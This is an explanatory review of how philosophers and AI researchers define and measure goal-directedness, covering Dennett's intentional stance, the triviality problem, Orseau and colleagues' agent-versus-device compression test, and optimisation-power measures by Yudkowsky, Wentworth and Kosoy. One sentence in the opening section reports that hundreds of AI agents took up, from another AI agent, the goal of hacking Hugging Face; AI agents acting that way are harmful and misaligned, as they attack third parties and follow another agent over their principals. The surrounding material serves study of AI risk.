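# Measuring whether a system is an agent: goal-directedness and its dependence on the observer

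## The question of whether a system has goals

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system organises its behaviour to bring about some outcome. Agency is the broader property of being a distinct system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. People routinely attribute both to one another, to animals and to machines, mostly without difficulty. It is harder to explain what these attributions mean, and harder still to devise a test that would show whether an unfamiliar system has either property, or to what degree.

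*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares three objects that the philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed: a stone, a thermostat and a computer that plays a game. One could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but one would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian mechanics predicts directly. A thermostat can be described about equally simply by its mechanism ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or by a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The paper's game-player is the policy network of AlphaGo, the part of DeepMind's Go program that proposes moves. It only reacts to the current board, and it plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state.

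The laws of physics apply equally to all three objects, so the difference must lie in how the object is built, how it behaves, or who is describing it.

Whether a system has goals matters in several fields. In the philosophy of action, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, so the question of goals comes before the question of freedom. The *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* reports that researchers in animal behaviour have for more than fifty years distinguished goal-directed action, which is flexible and demanding, from habit, which is automatic and rigid. A common argument about AI risk also applies only to systems that pursue goals. According to AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the argument is that AI systems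 that pursue goals very competently will probably achieve them more reliably than people achieve theirs, which is a serious danger if the systems' goals differ from ours. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face, and that they got this goal from another AI agent, not from a human. As a remedy, it proposes defining "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure whether an AI system has either.

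### Dennett's three stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways an opponent might predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent starts with the machine's physical state and uses the laws of nature to work out what its circuits will output. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, an opponent who knows the program assumes that every part works as designed and follows the instructions through. People predict when an alarm clock will ring in the same way, and the prediction fails if the clock is broken. From the intentional stance, the opponent treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, works out the best move given the rules and the aim of checkmate, and expects the computer to make it. By 1971, the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict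 from the design stance.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. After deciding to treat the system this way, the observer works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world. By default, these are all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The observer then works out which desires it ought to have, starting, for people, with desires such as survival, food and comfort. Finally, the observer predicts that the system will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The method seldom gives one exact prediction, but in a typical chess position it narrows a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen, which is still very informative.

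Dennett based a claim about what it is to have beliefs and desires on this procedure. In his 1971 paper, he counted a thing as an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategies for predicting it, and left open whether such systems really believe anything. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one.

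Dennett's intentional stance seems to attribute goals to far too many things. Dennett himself applied it to clams, apple trees and even lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground but sometimes being tricked into a worse one. His most awkward example was the lectern in his lecture room. A rational agent that believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world, and wanted above all to remain there, would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answers that attributing these beliefs to the lectern adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew it would not move and chose the beliefs to fit. With people, animals and computers, the stance often gives predictions that nobody could get by any other practical method.

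Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians who could predict the closing figures on Wall Street days ahead by tracking subatomic particles. If being a believer depends on a predictor's need for the short cut of attributing beliefs, humans would be believers for one another but mere mechanisms for the Martians. Dennett replied with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict every motion of the broker's fingers and every vibration of the vocal cords. But indefinitely many other motions, by indefinitely many other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and a Martian who doesn't see what those motions have in common has missed something real. In Dennett's view, observers are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective".

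### Patterns that need a point of view

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to make this half-way position exact with a much simpler kind of object. He printed six frames of 900 black and white dots, all produced by the same program. It printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each of ten rows, which gives five black squares. It then added random noise, much more to some frames than to others. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a frame with little noise can be sent in far fewer by giving the rule and a list of exceptions. Dennett's criterion is that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can find that description.

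If noise has flipped a quarter of the dots at random, the best possible code for the exceptions takes about 0.81 bits per dot, or some 730 bits for the frame, so using the pattern still saves some bits. If noise has flipped half of the dots, the code takes a full bit per dot and using the pattern saves nothing. By this criterion, the squares have vanished from the noisiest of Dennett's frames, although the same program printed all the frames.

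By this criterion, a pattern can exist whether or not anyone can see it. A human reader will see no order in one of the noisier frames when it is written as a string of hexadecimal digits, though the data are the same. The criterion also allows several patterns in one set of data. Dennett imagines two gamblers betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and works much harder for a lower error rate. Both get rich, and Dennett says there may be no ground for calling one of them right and the other wrong. This is a serious problem for measuring goals, since two observers could ascribe different goals to one system and both predict it well.

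For a case closer to agency, he turned to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. The rule is enough to predict everything in this world without error. In principle, someone could also build a general-purpose computer out of about ten trillion of these cells and have it play chess. An observer who knows this can predict what happens next by looking for White's best move instead of calculating cells. This prediction is riskier, because the chess program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine, but a person can make it in their head, without computing trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. The same object can therefore have both a complete physical description and a useful intentional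 one.

Philosophers still disagree about how real this makes beliefs and goals. Millhouse (2021) finds Dennett's commitment to realism unclear and proposes a stricter criterion, under which a physical system instantiates a pattern well only if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. This would prevent someone from reading a chess game into a heap of sand by using a translation that supplies the game itself.

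### The vocabulary of policies, utilities and models

Calculating with these ideas requires more exact terms. Most proposals take theirs from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act from rewards. The examples below use a thermostat.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each history of observations. The thermostat's policy is to heat with probability 1 if the last reading was cold and with probability 0 otherwise. A sticky switch might lower the first probability to 0.95. A *utility function* represents a goal by scoring outcomes, such as giving one point for every minute the room is comfortable.

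A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, adds the world in which the policy operates. It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. It usually also has a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The room, for example, could have three states: cold, comfortable and hot. Heating moves it one step up and switching off moves it one step down, as far as the scale allows. If only the comfortable state carries a reward, a policy is optimal when it heats a cold room and switches off in a hot one. In the comfortable state the two actions are equally good, because either takes the room out of that state and the next action brings it back.

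A *causal model* is a graph of variables that shows how each would respond if someone intervened to set others. In the thermostat's graph, arrows run from the room's temperature to the thermometer, from the thermometer to the heater, and from the heater to the room's temperature a little later. The graph implies that a candle under the thermometer will switch off the heater even in a cold room. Watching the undisturbed thermostat would not reveal this.

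### The triviality problem

It now seems easy to define a goal-directed system as one whose policy is optimal for some utility function. Unfortunately every system satisfies the definition, and two lines are enough to show it:

1. Give utility 1 whenever the system does what it in fact does in that situation, and 0 whenever it does anything else. No other policy can score higher.
2. Give utility 0 to every outcome. All policies tie for best, the system's own among them.

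AI Impacts illustrates the first line with a creature that merely twitches on the ground: its twitching is optimal for a utility function that rewards just those twitches. For deterministic systems this is a theorem. The second line comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which is the task of inferring a utility function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call the difficulty degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. They proved exactly which ones do. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

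(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the transition probabilities under action a, P_π holds those under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state if the system follows its policy. The inequality therefore means that taking action a for one step would not lead to a better state, on average, than following the policy, whatever the starting state. If R = 0, the left side is zero for every policy.

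Non-zero rewards can also make a preposterous goal fit the observed behavior. If the thermostat is wired backwards, so that it heats a hot room and lets a cold one stay cold, its policy is optimal under a reward function that favors both extremes over comfortable temperatures. Requiring the observed policy to be the *only* optimal one excludes R = 0, but Vaidyanath notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of Ng and Russell's paper, that rewards arbitrarily close to zero still pass. If a reward function passes, so does the same function divided by a million.

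Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose the environments needs only a small number of experiments to recover an optimal agent's rewards, up to a change of scale and a constant. But a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with every series of experiments. A system indifferent between all outcomes may behave exactly as a system with preferences would, so any method guaranteed to recognise indifference would misjudge some system that has preferences. Their result also assumes that the system acts optimally. Without any assumption about rationality, the problem has no solution, a result that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) credits to Armstrong and Mindermann. An observer can therefore use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an agent's goal but, as Orseau and colleagues point out, not to decide whether to count a system as an agent.

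A well-known argument about AI risk holds that a superintelligent system would have coherent preferences, since otherwise people could exploit it, and that it would therefore maximise expected utility and so pursue goals. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his objection to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the objection as technically sound.

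On the *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*'s reading, the same comment also contains the most promising repair, which is to ask whether utility maximisation is the best or simplest explanation of the behaviour. A utility function that lists every twitch is probably as complicated as a mechanical account of the twitching, so it explains nothing that the mechanical account did not. Dennett had dismissed the lectern for much the same reason. The repair works, but it depends entirely on comparing explanations, and somebody has to decide which goals are admissible and what counts as simple. Richard Ngo concluded that coherence arguments apply to real systems only after people have restricted the possible preferences to those that humans consider relevant.

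### Outside, inside, and relative to an observer

A measure of goal-directedness may use only a system's behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs, or it may look for internal states that represent a goal and steer the system towards it. The choice reflects an old disagreement in philosophy. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs would be real only if the pattern visible in behaviour also appeared as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thought behaviour could have that pattern without any such counterpart, much as a bird's wing conforms to principles of aerodynamics that are not written anywhere in the wing. The two kinds of measure could give different results for AlphaGo's policy network. Its play strongly suggests the goal of winning, but it is an open question whether anything in its weights represents that goal.

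*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both approaches. It raises conceptual and technical problems for a leading behavioural definition. It also argues that investigators who search for goals inside a system have trouble saying what would count as one, because nobody has specified the objectives they are probing for. It concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

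Whether that follows depends on what "objective" requires. A quantity is observer-relative if it depends on the measurer's choices or knowledge as well as on the system. Orseau and colleagues accept that agency is observer-relative, because the result varies with the observer's prior knowledge and how efficiently the observer can apply each stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* similarly draws on Dennett to argue that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, though there is a fact about how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer. An observer-relative measure can still be exact if the observer is specified. Orseau and colleagues define the observer mathematically, with stated prior probabilities, so that anyone who applies the definition to the same record of behaviour gets the same answer.

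## Comparing an agent explanation with a device explanation

Orseau and colleagues define an observer that takes a record of a system's inputs and behaviour. The observer computes how probable that behaviour would be if the system were an agent, and how probable it would be if the system were a device. From these two probabilities, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

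Simon McGregor's *The Bayesian stance* (2017), a forerunner of this approach, concerns as-if agents, which behave as a rational agent would, whether or not they truly are agents. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) repeat its definition in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They say that a system is an as-if agent, relative to a theory of rationality and some cognitive parameters, if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that the theory recommends. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that Caspar Oesterheld had also combined the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem, for cellular automata (grid worlds such as the Game of Life), but without a specific model of how an agent behaves. Orseau and colleagues supply such a model and a rival model to compare it with.

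### Two ways of specifying a policy

At each step the system receives an input and returns an output. The method assumes that somebody has already decided where the system ends and what counts as its inputs and outputs.

The observer can describe the system as a device by writing down its policy directly. Describing it as an agent involves writing down a utility function u and a model of the environment, then calculating which actions have the highest expected discounted utility. The agent takes one of these actions with probability 1 − ε and mistakenly takes some other action with probability ε. The model may also be wrong, in which case the agent acts on false beliefs, which it can correct as it learns.

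An agent explanation and a device explanation both specify a policy, and the same policy can have both kinds of explanation. "Agent" and "device" therefore refer here to two ways of describing a system, not two kinds of mechanism.

The observer does not know in advance which device or which goal it is looking at, so it averages over all the candidates:

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

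Here x is the whole record of inputs and y the whole record of outputs. The weights w are prior probabilities and add up to one within each sum. In the second line, π_u is the policy of an agent with goal u, averaged over every error rate ε from 0 to 1. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives each of the two mixtures a probability of one half. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

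P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

### Why this is a test of compression

An efficient code assigns shorter codewords to more probable messages. The best possible code uses about −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, so a record with probability 1/8 takes three bits. With natural logarithms, the length is in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. The negative log-likelihood of a record is therefore its length in a code based on the explanation being tested.

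If L_d = −ln M_d and L_g = −ln M_g are the two lengths, the posterior becomes

P(agent | x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(L_d − L_g)).

Each nat by which the agent explanation is shorter than the device explanation multiplies the odds in its favour by e, or about 2.72. Dennett's criterion for a pattern compared one description with a dot-by-dot list, whereas this test compares two descriptions with each other. The length L_g already includes the nats needed to name the goal, which come to ln 4, or 1.39 nats, when there are four equally weighted goals. The rest of L_g encodes the system's errors and its choices between equally good moves.

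A goal can shorten the description because outcomes are sometimes easier to predict than movements. *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) describes a ball that rolls down a slope into one of two chutes, and a small blob on the floor that ends up under the correct chute in nine trials out of ten. A scientist who doesn't know how the blob works inside, and has no concept of a goal, can still predict which way it will set off by reasoning back from the outcome. Suppose that half of all releases send the ball left, and that a release determines the chute with 99% reliability. The blob can go right after a leftward release only if it misses the ball, which happens in at most 10% of all trials, or if the ball takes the unexpected chute, which adds at most 1%. In every 100 trials, then, the blob goes right after at most 11 of the 50 leftward releases, so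 it goes left after at least 39 of them, or 78%.

### The gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small maze containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. Each of the four possible goals is to reach a particular balloon. The agents know the maze, and the observer computes the best moves from every position for each goal.

The devices, by contrast, react only to the kind of cell in front of them (wall, empty or one of the four colours) and to their own last action. This gives 24 possible contexts and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules for choosing one of four actions in each. The observer also allows for noisy rules, and learns each context separately. If the triangle has taken an action k times in n visits to a context, the observer predicts that action on the next visit with probability (k + 1)/(n + 4). The first action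 in a new context therefore gets probability 1/4, and if the triangle keeps repeating it, the probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

A tight loop of four moves through empty cells uses only four contexts, and the same action always follows each one. Over 25 steps this rule gives a code length of about 18.1 nats, close to the 18.01 that the paper reports for its own circling triangle.

For the agents, the observer learns a single error rate that applies everywhere. A faultless route of 20 steps, with one best move at each step, has a probability of 1/21 under the right goal. Specifying the goal divides that probability by four, so the whole route takes about 4.4 nats to encode. It would take 27.7 nats if each move were chosen at random from four equally likely options.

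| Behaviour | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Agent's lead (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | −19.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | +6.9 |
| Detour to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | +11.5 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | −25.5 |
| Changing goals, with switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | +34.2 |
| Changing goals, with switching not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 | −27.7 |
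| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | −2.5 |

For the straight path, the agent explanation is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats shorter than the device explanation. Since e^6.85 is about 944, the odds that the triangle is an agent are 944 to 1, which is a probability of 944/945, or 99.9%. For the random path, the agent explanation is 2.47 nats longer, so the odds are e^−2.47, or 0.085 to 1, and the probability is 0.085/1.085, or about 8%.

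In the second result, neither explanation captures any pattern in the 100 random moves. Treating the moves as rolls of a fair four-sided die gives a code length of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, which is shorter than either explanation's. The posterior still gives the device 92%, because the formula compares only two explanations and the device's code length is the shorter of the two. The agent explanation of the circling triangle is also worse than the die, which needs 34.7 nats for 25 steps. The posterior shows which explanation is better, but the code lengths are needed to judge whether the better one is any good.

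*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares the agent explanation with chance instead. Its measure is the probability of getting the observed policy by drawing a reward function at random and taking an optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by picking an action at random for every state. Enumerating reward functions is intractable, so the paper proposes training a classifier on equal numbers of policies produced in each way. If the classifier gives probability p that a policy was produced in the first way, the measure is p/(1 − p), the same odds that Bayes' rule gives with an equal prior. This removes the problem with random behaviour, but a simple reflex is also very unlike chance, so the ratio no longer shows whether a mechanical description would have done as well.

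The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it still counts as an agent by a wide margin. Blue is hard to reach, so even an inefficient route there is strong evidence of agency. When the triangle follows walls, it counts as a device, because a rule to turn right when facing a wall predicts its path very well. (The paper reports a lead of 17.24 nats for the device, but the two lengths it gives differ by 25.46.) Avoiding walls is not one of the four permitted goals. Adding it might not change much, because in an open space several moves avoid the walls equally well, and the agent formula has to divide the probability among them.

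### Letting the agent change its mind

The result for the triangle that changes goals depends entirely on whether the observer's model of an agent allows such changes. The triangle heads for one balloon, then turns away and makes for the green one. An observer who assumes a single goal sees a very inefficient route to any balloon and prefers the device explanation by 27.7 nats. The psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had noted that people often change goals partway, so Orseau and colleagues also built an agent mixture that gives a change of goal a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. With this mixture, the agent explanation shrinks from 92.14 nats to 30.30, and the observer prefers it by 34.2 nats.

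If the system never changes its goal, allowing for a change adds at most ln(t + 1) nats, which is only 3.9 after 50 steps. Each switch must still carry a penalty, because otherwise an observer could cut any wandering path into short pieces and find a goal for each piece. The penalty means that a system counts as an agent only if it rarely switches goals.

Both observers saw the same moves and considered the same four balloons, but only one of them knew something about how people behave. As a result, they reached opposite conclusions, and each was almost certain. The observer-relativity that Orseau and colleagues accept can therefore have a large effect.

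Telling which explanation is right is also hard, because the experimenter supplies the triangle's moves and no path has a correct explanation to check against. The paper judges the results by whether they look sensible and leaves a comparison with human judgements to later work.

### The interpreter and the speed prior

Four goals and 24 contexts suit one small maze. For a definition that would apply to any system, Orseau and colleagues turn to a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It admits every program, in some chosen programming language, that predicts a system's outputs. A program of ℓ bits receives the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. If some program d* describes the system correctly, then

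M_d(y | x) ≥ 2^−ℓ(d*) · d*(y | x).

The mixture's code for the record is at most ℓ(d*) bits longer than d*'s code, however long the record grows. The extra bits come from the observer's initial ignorance, and its later predictions are almost perfect. The full calculation is an ideal that no computer can carry out.

This very generality causes a difficulty, which the paper raises itself. A planning procedure is also a program. Somebody can write an interpreter that takes a utility function, computes the best actions and outputs them, and the interpreter together with the utility function is then a device. If the interpreter is c bits long, every computable agent has a device description at most c bits longer than its agent description. So M_d is at least 2^−c times M_g, and the posterior formula gives

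P(agent | x, y) ≤ 1 / (1 + 2^−c).

The evidence for agency cannot exceed c bits, even if the observer watches a superb chess player for a century. The value of c depends on the programming language. If c is 10, the probability of agency can still reach 99.9%. In a language with planning built in, c would be close to zero, and no system's probability of agency could rise much above 50%.

If the observer also uses Solomonoff's prior for utility functions, as the paper suggests, a similar argument limits the device explanation's lead over the agent explanation. As in the triviality problem, a utility function can reward exactly the outputs that a deterministic device produces. Specifying this function takes as many bits as the device's program, plus a constant. Learning that the error rate is zero takes another log₂(T + 1) bits over T steps, or about ten bits for a thousand steps, so the lead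 can grow only slowly. When both priors are universal, the verdict may therefore depend on the fixed number of bits needed to translate one kind of description into the other, which is a property of the description language rather than of the system.

McGregor and colleagues argue against this approach with a no-go theorem, which states that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a special class of agents. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), adds that the approach assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the start. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they say that every physical system has both an agent description and a device description. But this means that the priors alone have to separate agents from devices. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) drops the comparison of predictions and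 tests only whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent.

Orseau and colleagues' own remedy is to penalise computing time. They use Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which favours programs that are fast as well as short. In one standard form, it divides a program's weight by its running time, so doubling the time has the same effect as adding one bit to the program's length. A planner that searched every sequence of 20 moves in the maze would examine 4²⁰, or 2⁴⁰, sequences, which would add a penalty of about 40 bits to its description as a device. This penalty on running the planner through an interpreter raises the ceiling on agency.

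The agent mixture, however, does the same planning without a computation penalty, because it takes its policies directly from the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for computing optimal actions. If every device also has an agent description, the observer may now see agents everywhere, because only the devices are penalized for computation. To compensate, the paper suggests giving a utility function of ℓ(u) bits the weight 2^−2ℓ(u) instead of 2^−ℓ(u), so that each bit of a goal's description counts twice.

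The correction affects the right cases. Suppose a device's program takes 500 bits and a utility function that merely copies it takes about as many. The correction doubles the utility function's count to 1,000 bits, so the device explanation is favored by about 500 bits, minus any penalty for running time. The goal of winning at Go is so much shorter than the weights of AlphaGo's policy network that doubling its length makes little difference. However, the paper offers the factor of two only as an example and does not derive it, and a factor of 1.5 or 3 would move the boundary. The paper also mentions that the prior could be fitted to a particular observer's computing power and background knowledge, which would at least make clear where the number comes from.

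### Tiny choices and lucky rocks

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections that do not depend on universal priors. First, a system that makes a single two-way choice has so few possible behaviours that its policy is already too short for any goal to compress. Second, compression depends only on what a system actually does, so a lucky accident may be classified as an agent. The paper's example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, though nobody would say it was trying to reduce it.

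The gridworld formulas, reduced to two actions and one candidate goal, can test both objections. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right and always takes the turn that leads to cheese. If it faces the same choice ten times, with the cheese always on the right, the device and agent formulas both give its behaviour a probability of 1/11. The odds between the two explanations are even, and would still be even after a million repetitions, because "always goes right" and "always goes for the cheese" make the same predictions.

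When the situation varies, the device explanation has to be fitted to the mouse's behavior in each situation separately, while the agent explanation carries over from one situation to the next.

| Ten observations | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Mouse, one situation ten times | 1/11 | 1/11 | even |
| Mouse, two situations five times each | 1/36 | 1/11 | 3.3 to 1 for the agent |
| Mouse, ten situations once each | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | 93 to 1 for the agent |
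| Rock, five narrow pipes and five wide ones | 1/36 | 1/2,772 | 77 to 1 for the device |

Ten observations can provide no evidence or a lot of it, depending on how varied they are. This partly answers the objection about tiny behaviours. But if a system can only ever face one two-way choice, a goal can save one bit at most, and there is no richer data to collect. Even odds are arguably correct in that case, since a single left turn is hardly evidence of anything, but the method then can't classify systems that Kenton and colleagues would like to classify.

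The agent explanation's lead for the mouse also depends on which devices the observer considers. A device that turns towards the smell of cheese covers all ten situations with one short rule, and most of the lead disappears once the observer considers such a device. The same is true of the thermostat. A variety of situations favours the agent explanation only when no simple reflex fits them all, as in a maze where the mouse must sometimes walk away from the cheese to reach it.

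The rock is an easier case. In the last row of the table, a "small" object blocks a narrow pipe and a "large" one blocks a wide pipe. The rock is always small, so it is optimal in five pipes and useless in the other five, and the agent explanation fails. With only one pipe, the formulas give even odds, so the method neither classifies the rock as an agent nor rules it out. Luck also becomes less plausible as the number of situations grows. A device that chose its responses by coin toss would match the best action in ten different two-way situations only once in 1,024 times.

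A rock lodged in a pipe produces no data about what it would do in other pipes unless somebody moves it there, and a method that takes the record as given doesn't call for that experiment. Kenton and colleagues build the experiment into their definition of an agent, which depends on whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Even with more observations, the two approaches would still disagree about some systems. For example, a trained network that finds its way through many different mazes would score very well on compression, but under Kenton and colleagues' definition it is generally not an agent once training has stopped, because its policy can no longer adapt.

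## Measuring optimisation in bits against the complexity of the goal

A passenger in a strange city may be unable to predict which way a friend will turn at each junction, yet be sure that the drive will end at the airport. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure this kind of steering by how small a target a system hits. Where Orseau and colleagues need a list of rival devices, Yudkowsky needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a baseline, which gives each outcome's probability if nothing were optimising. The observer adds up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, then takes minus the logarithm:

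optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved).

A panel of ten switches, for example, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. Suppose all settings are equally likely beforehand, settings with more switches on are better, and a machine sets every switch to on. It has achieved the best of 1,024 outcomes, which is 10 bits of optimisation. If it had left one switch off, eleven settings would have been at least as good, and it would have achieved log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits.

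Changing the ranking or the baseline changes the result, even though all ten switches are on in every row:

| Ranking | Baseline | Chance of doing as well | Bits |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| More switches on is better | Each switch on with probability 50% | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| Only the first switch matters | Each switch on with probability 50% | 1/2 | 1 |
| More switches off is better | Each switch on with probability 50% | 1 | 0 |
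| More switches on is better | Each switch on with probability 90% | 0.35 | 1.5 |

The ranking also determines which parts of the world matter when measuring optimisation. Forcing a switch into a known position removes one bit of uncertainty, but by the second law of thermodynamics that uncertainty has to move elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Yudkowsky points out that this counts as optimisation only because people care about the switch and not about the photon.

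The baseline is equally a matter of choice. People tend to use their own abilities as the baseline, so they give a program little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, however hard a chimpanzee would find it. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could treat all its victories as the result of the single effort of writing the program, while someone measuring game by game would count each victory separately.

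Comments on Yudkowsky's post raise two further objections. The first is that the formula ignores effort, so a system that tries a million settings and keeps the best one gets the same score as a system that finds that setting immediately. The second is that a high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 times.

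This measure also has the triviality problem. Thirty tosses of a coin always produce some sequence, and a ranking that puts this sequence first gives the coin 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky therefore requires that stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the total description of what happens. Naming one sequence out of 2³⁰ takes 30 bits, so stating the coin's supposed goal doesn't shorten the description. There must also be no better description that leaves out goals. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is enough, and adding a goal doesn't improve the description.

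### Optimising as shortening a description

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) describes optimising a system as reducing the number of bits needed to represent its state in a particular encoding. This is equivalent to maximising expected utility.

The proof is short if the number of outcomes is finite. Given a utility function u, assign each outcome x the probability

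Q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The best code for Q spends −log₂ Q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x) bits on outcome x. Because log₂ Z is the same whatever the system does, each extra unit of expected utility shortens the expected description by one bit. If a cold room has utility 0, a cool one 1 and a comfortable one 2, then Z = 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the three codewords ideally take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. A heater that turns a cold room into a comfortable one saves two bits.

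The expected length also equals the entropy of the outcomes plus their divergence from Q. An optimiser can therefore reduce it by making the outcomes more predictable or by bringing their distribution closer to Q.

As a test for goals, however, this equivalence has the same weakness as a free choice of utility function. After a landslide, somebody can devise an encoding that gives the exact arrangement of the rocks the shortest codeword, and under that encoding the landslide is an excellent optimiser. To prevent this, the observer has to fix the encoding beforehand or subtract the number of bits needed to specify it.

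### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, subtracts that cost. Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, scores policies instead of outcomes. One version of the measure compares a policy π with a policy π′ drawn at random:

g′(π) = sup over U, M of ( log₂ 1/Pr[π′ does at least as well as π] − K(U, M) ).

U is a candidate utility function, and "does at least as well" means that π′ has at least as much expected utility. M is a programming language that represents the system's beliefs through a Solomonoff prior, which makes worlds with shorter programs in M more probable. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that specifies both U and M. The supremum ("sup") is in effect the highest value that any pair of U and M can reach.

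The first term is Yudkowsky's optimisation power with policies in place of outcomes, and the second is the price of the goal and the beliefs. Kosoy slightly prefers a closely related version, which replaces the probability with the length of a program:

g(π) = sup over U, M of ( min K(π′) − K(U, M) ).

The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π. In g′, simpler policies are more likely to be drawn, and a policy with a k-bit program has a probability of roughly 2^−k. If some k-bit policy does at least as well as π, the first term of g′ is at most about k, so g′ cannot exceed g by more than a constant. Kosoy left open whether g and g′ always agree to within a constant.

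Suppose that the shortest program for the policy of a mouse in a maze takes 1,000 bits. With invented figures, the candidate goals might compare as follows:

| Goal | Shortest policy that does as well (bits) | Goal and beliefs (bits) | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach the cheese | 900 | 50 | 850 |
| Do exactly what this mouse does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Indifference to everything | 5 | 10 | −5 |

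The made-to-fit goal in the second row is harder to satisfy than reaching the cheese, which adds 100 bits to the first term. But specifying it means specifying the mouse's whole policy, which adds 950 bits to the goal's complexity. Making a goal only partly to fit does not raise the score either. Adding "and turn left at the third junction" might take ten bits, but a competing program can also acquire that quirk with about ten bits. In the last row, the system is indifferent, so every policy satisfies its goal equally well, including the simplest one. Both lines of the triviality argument therefore yield a score of about zero.

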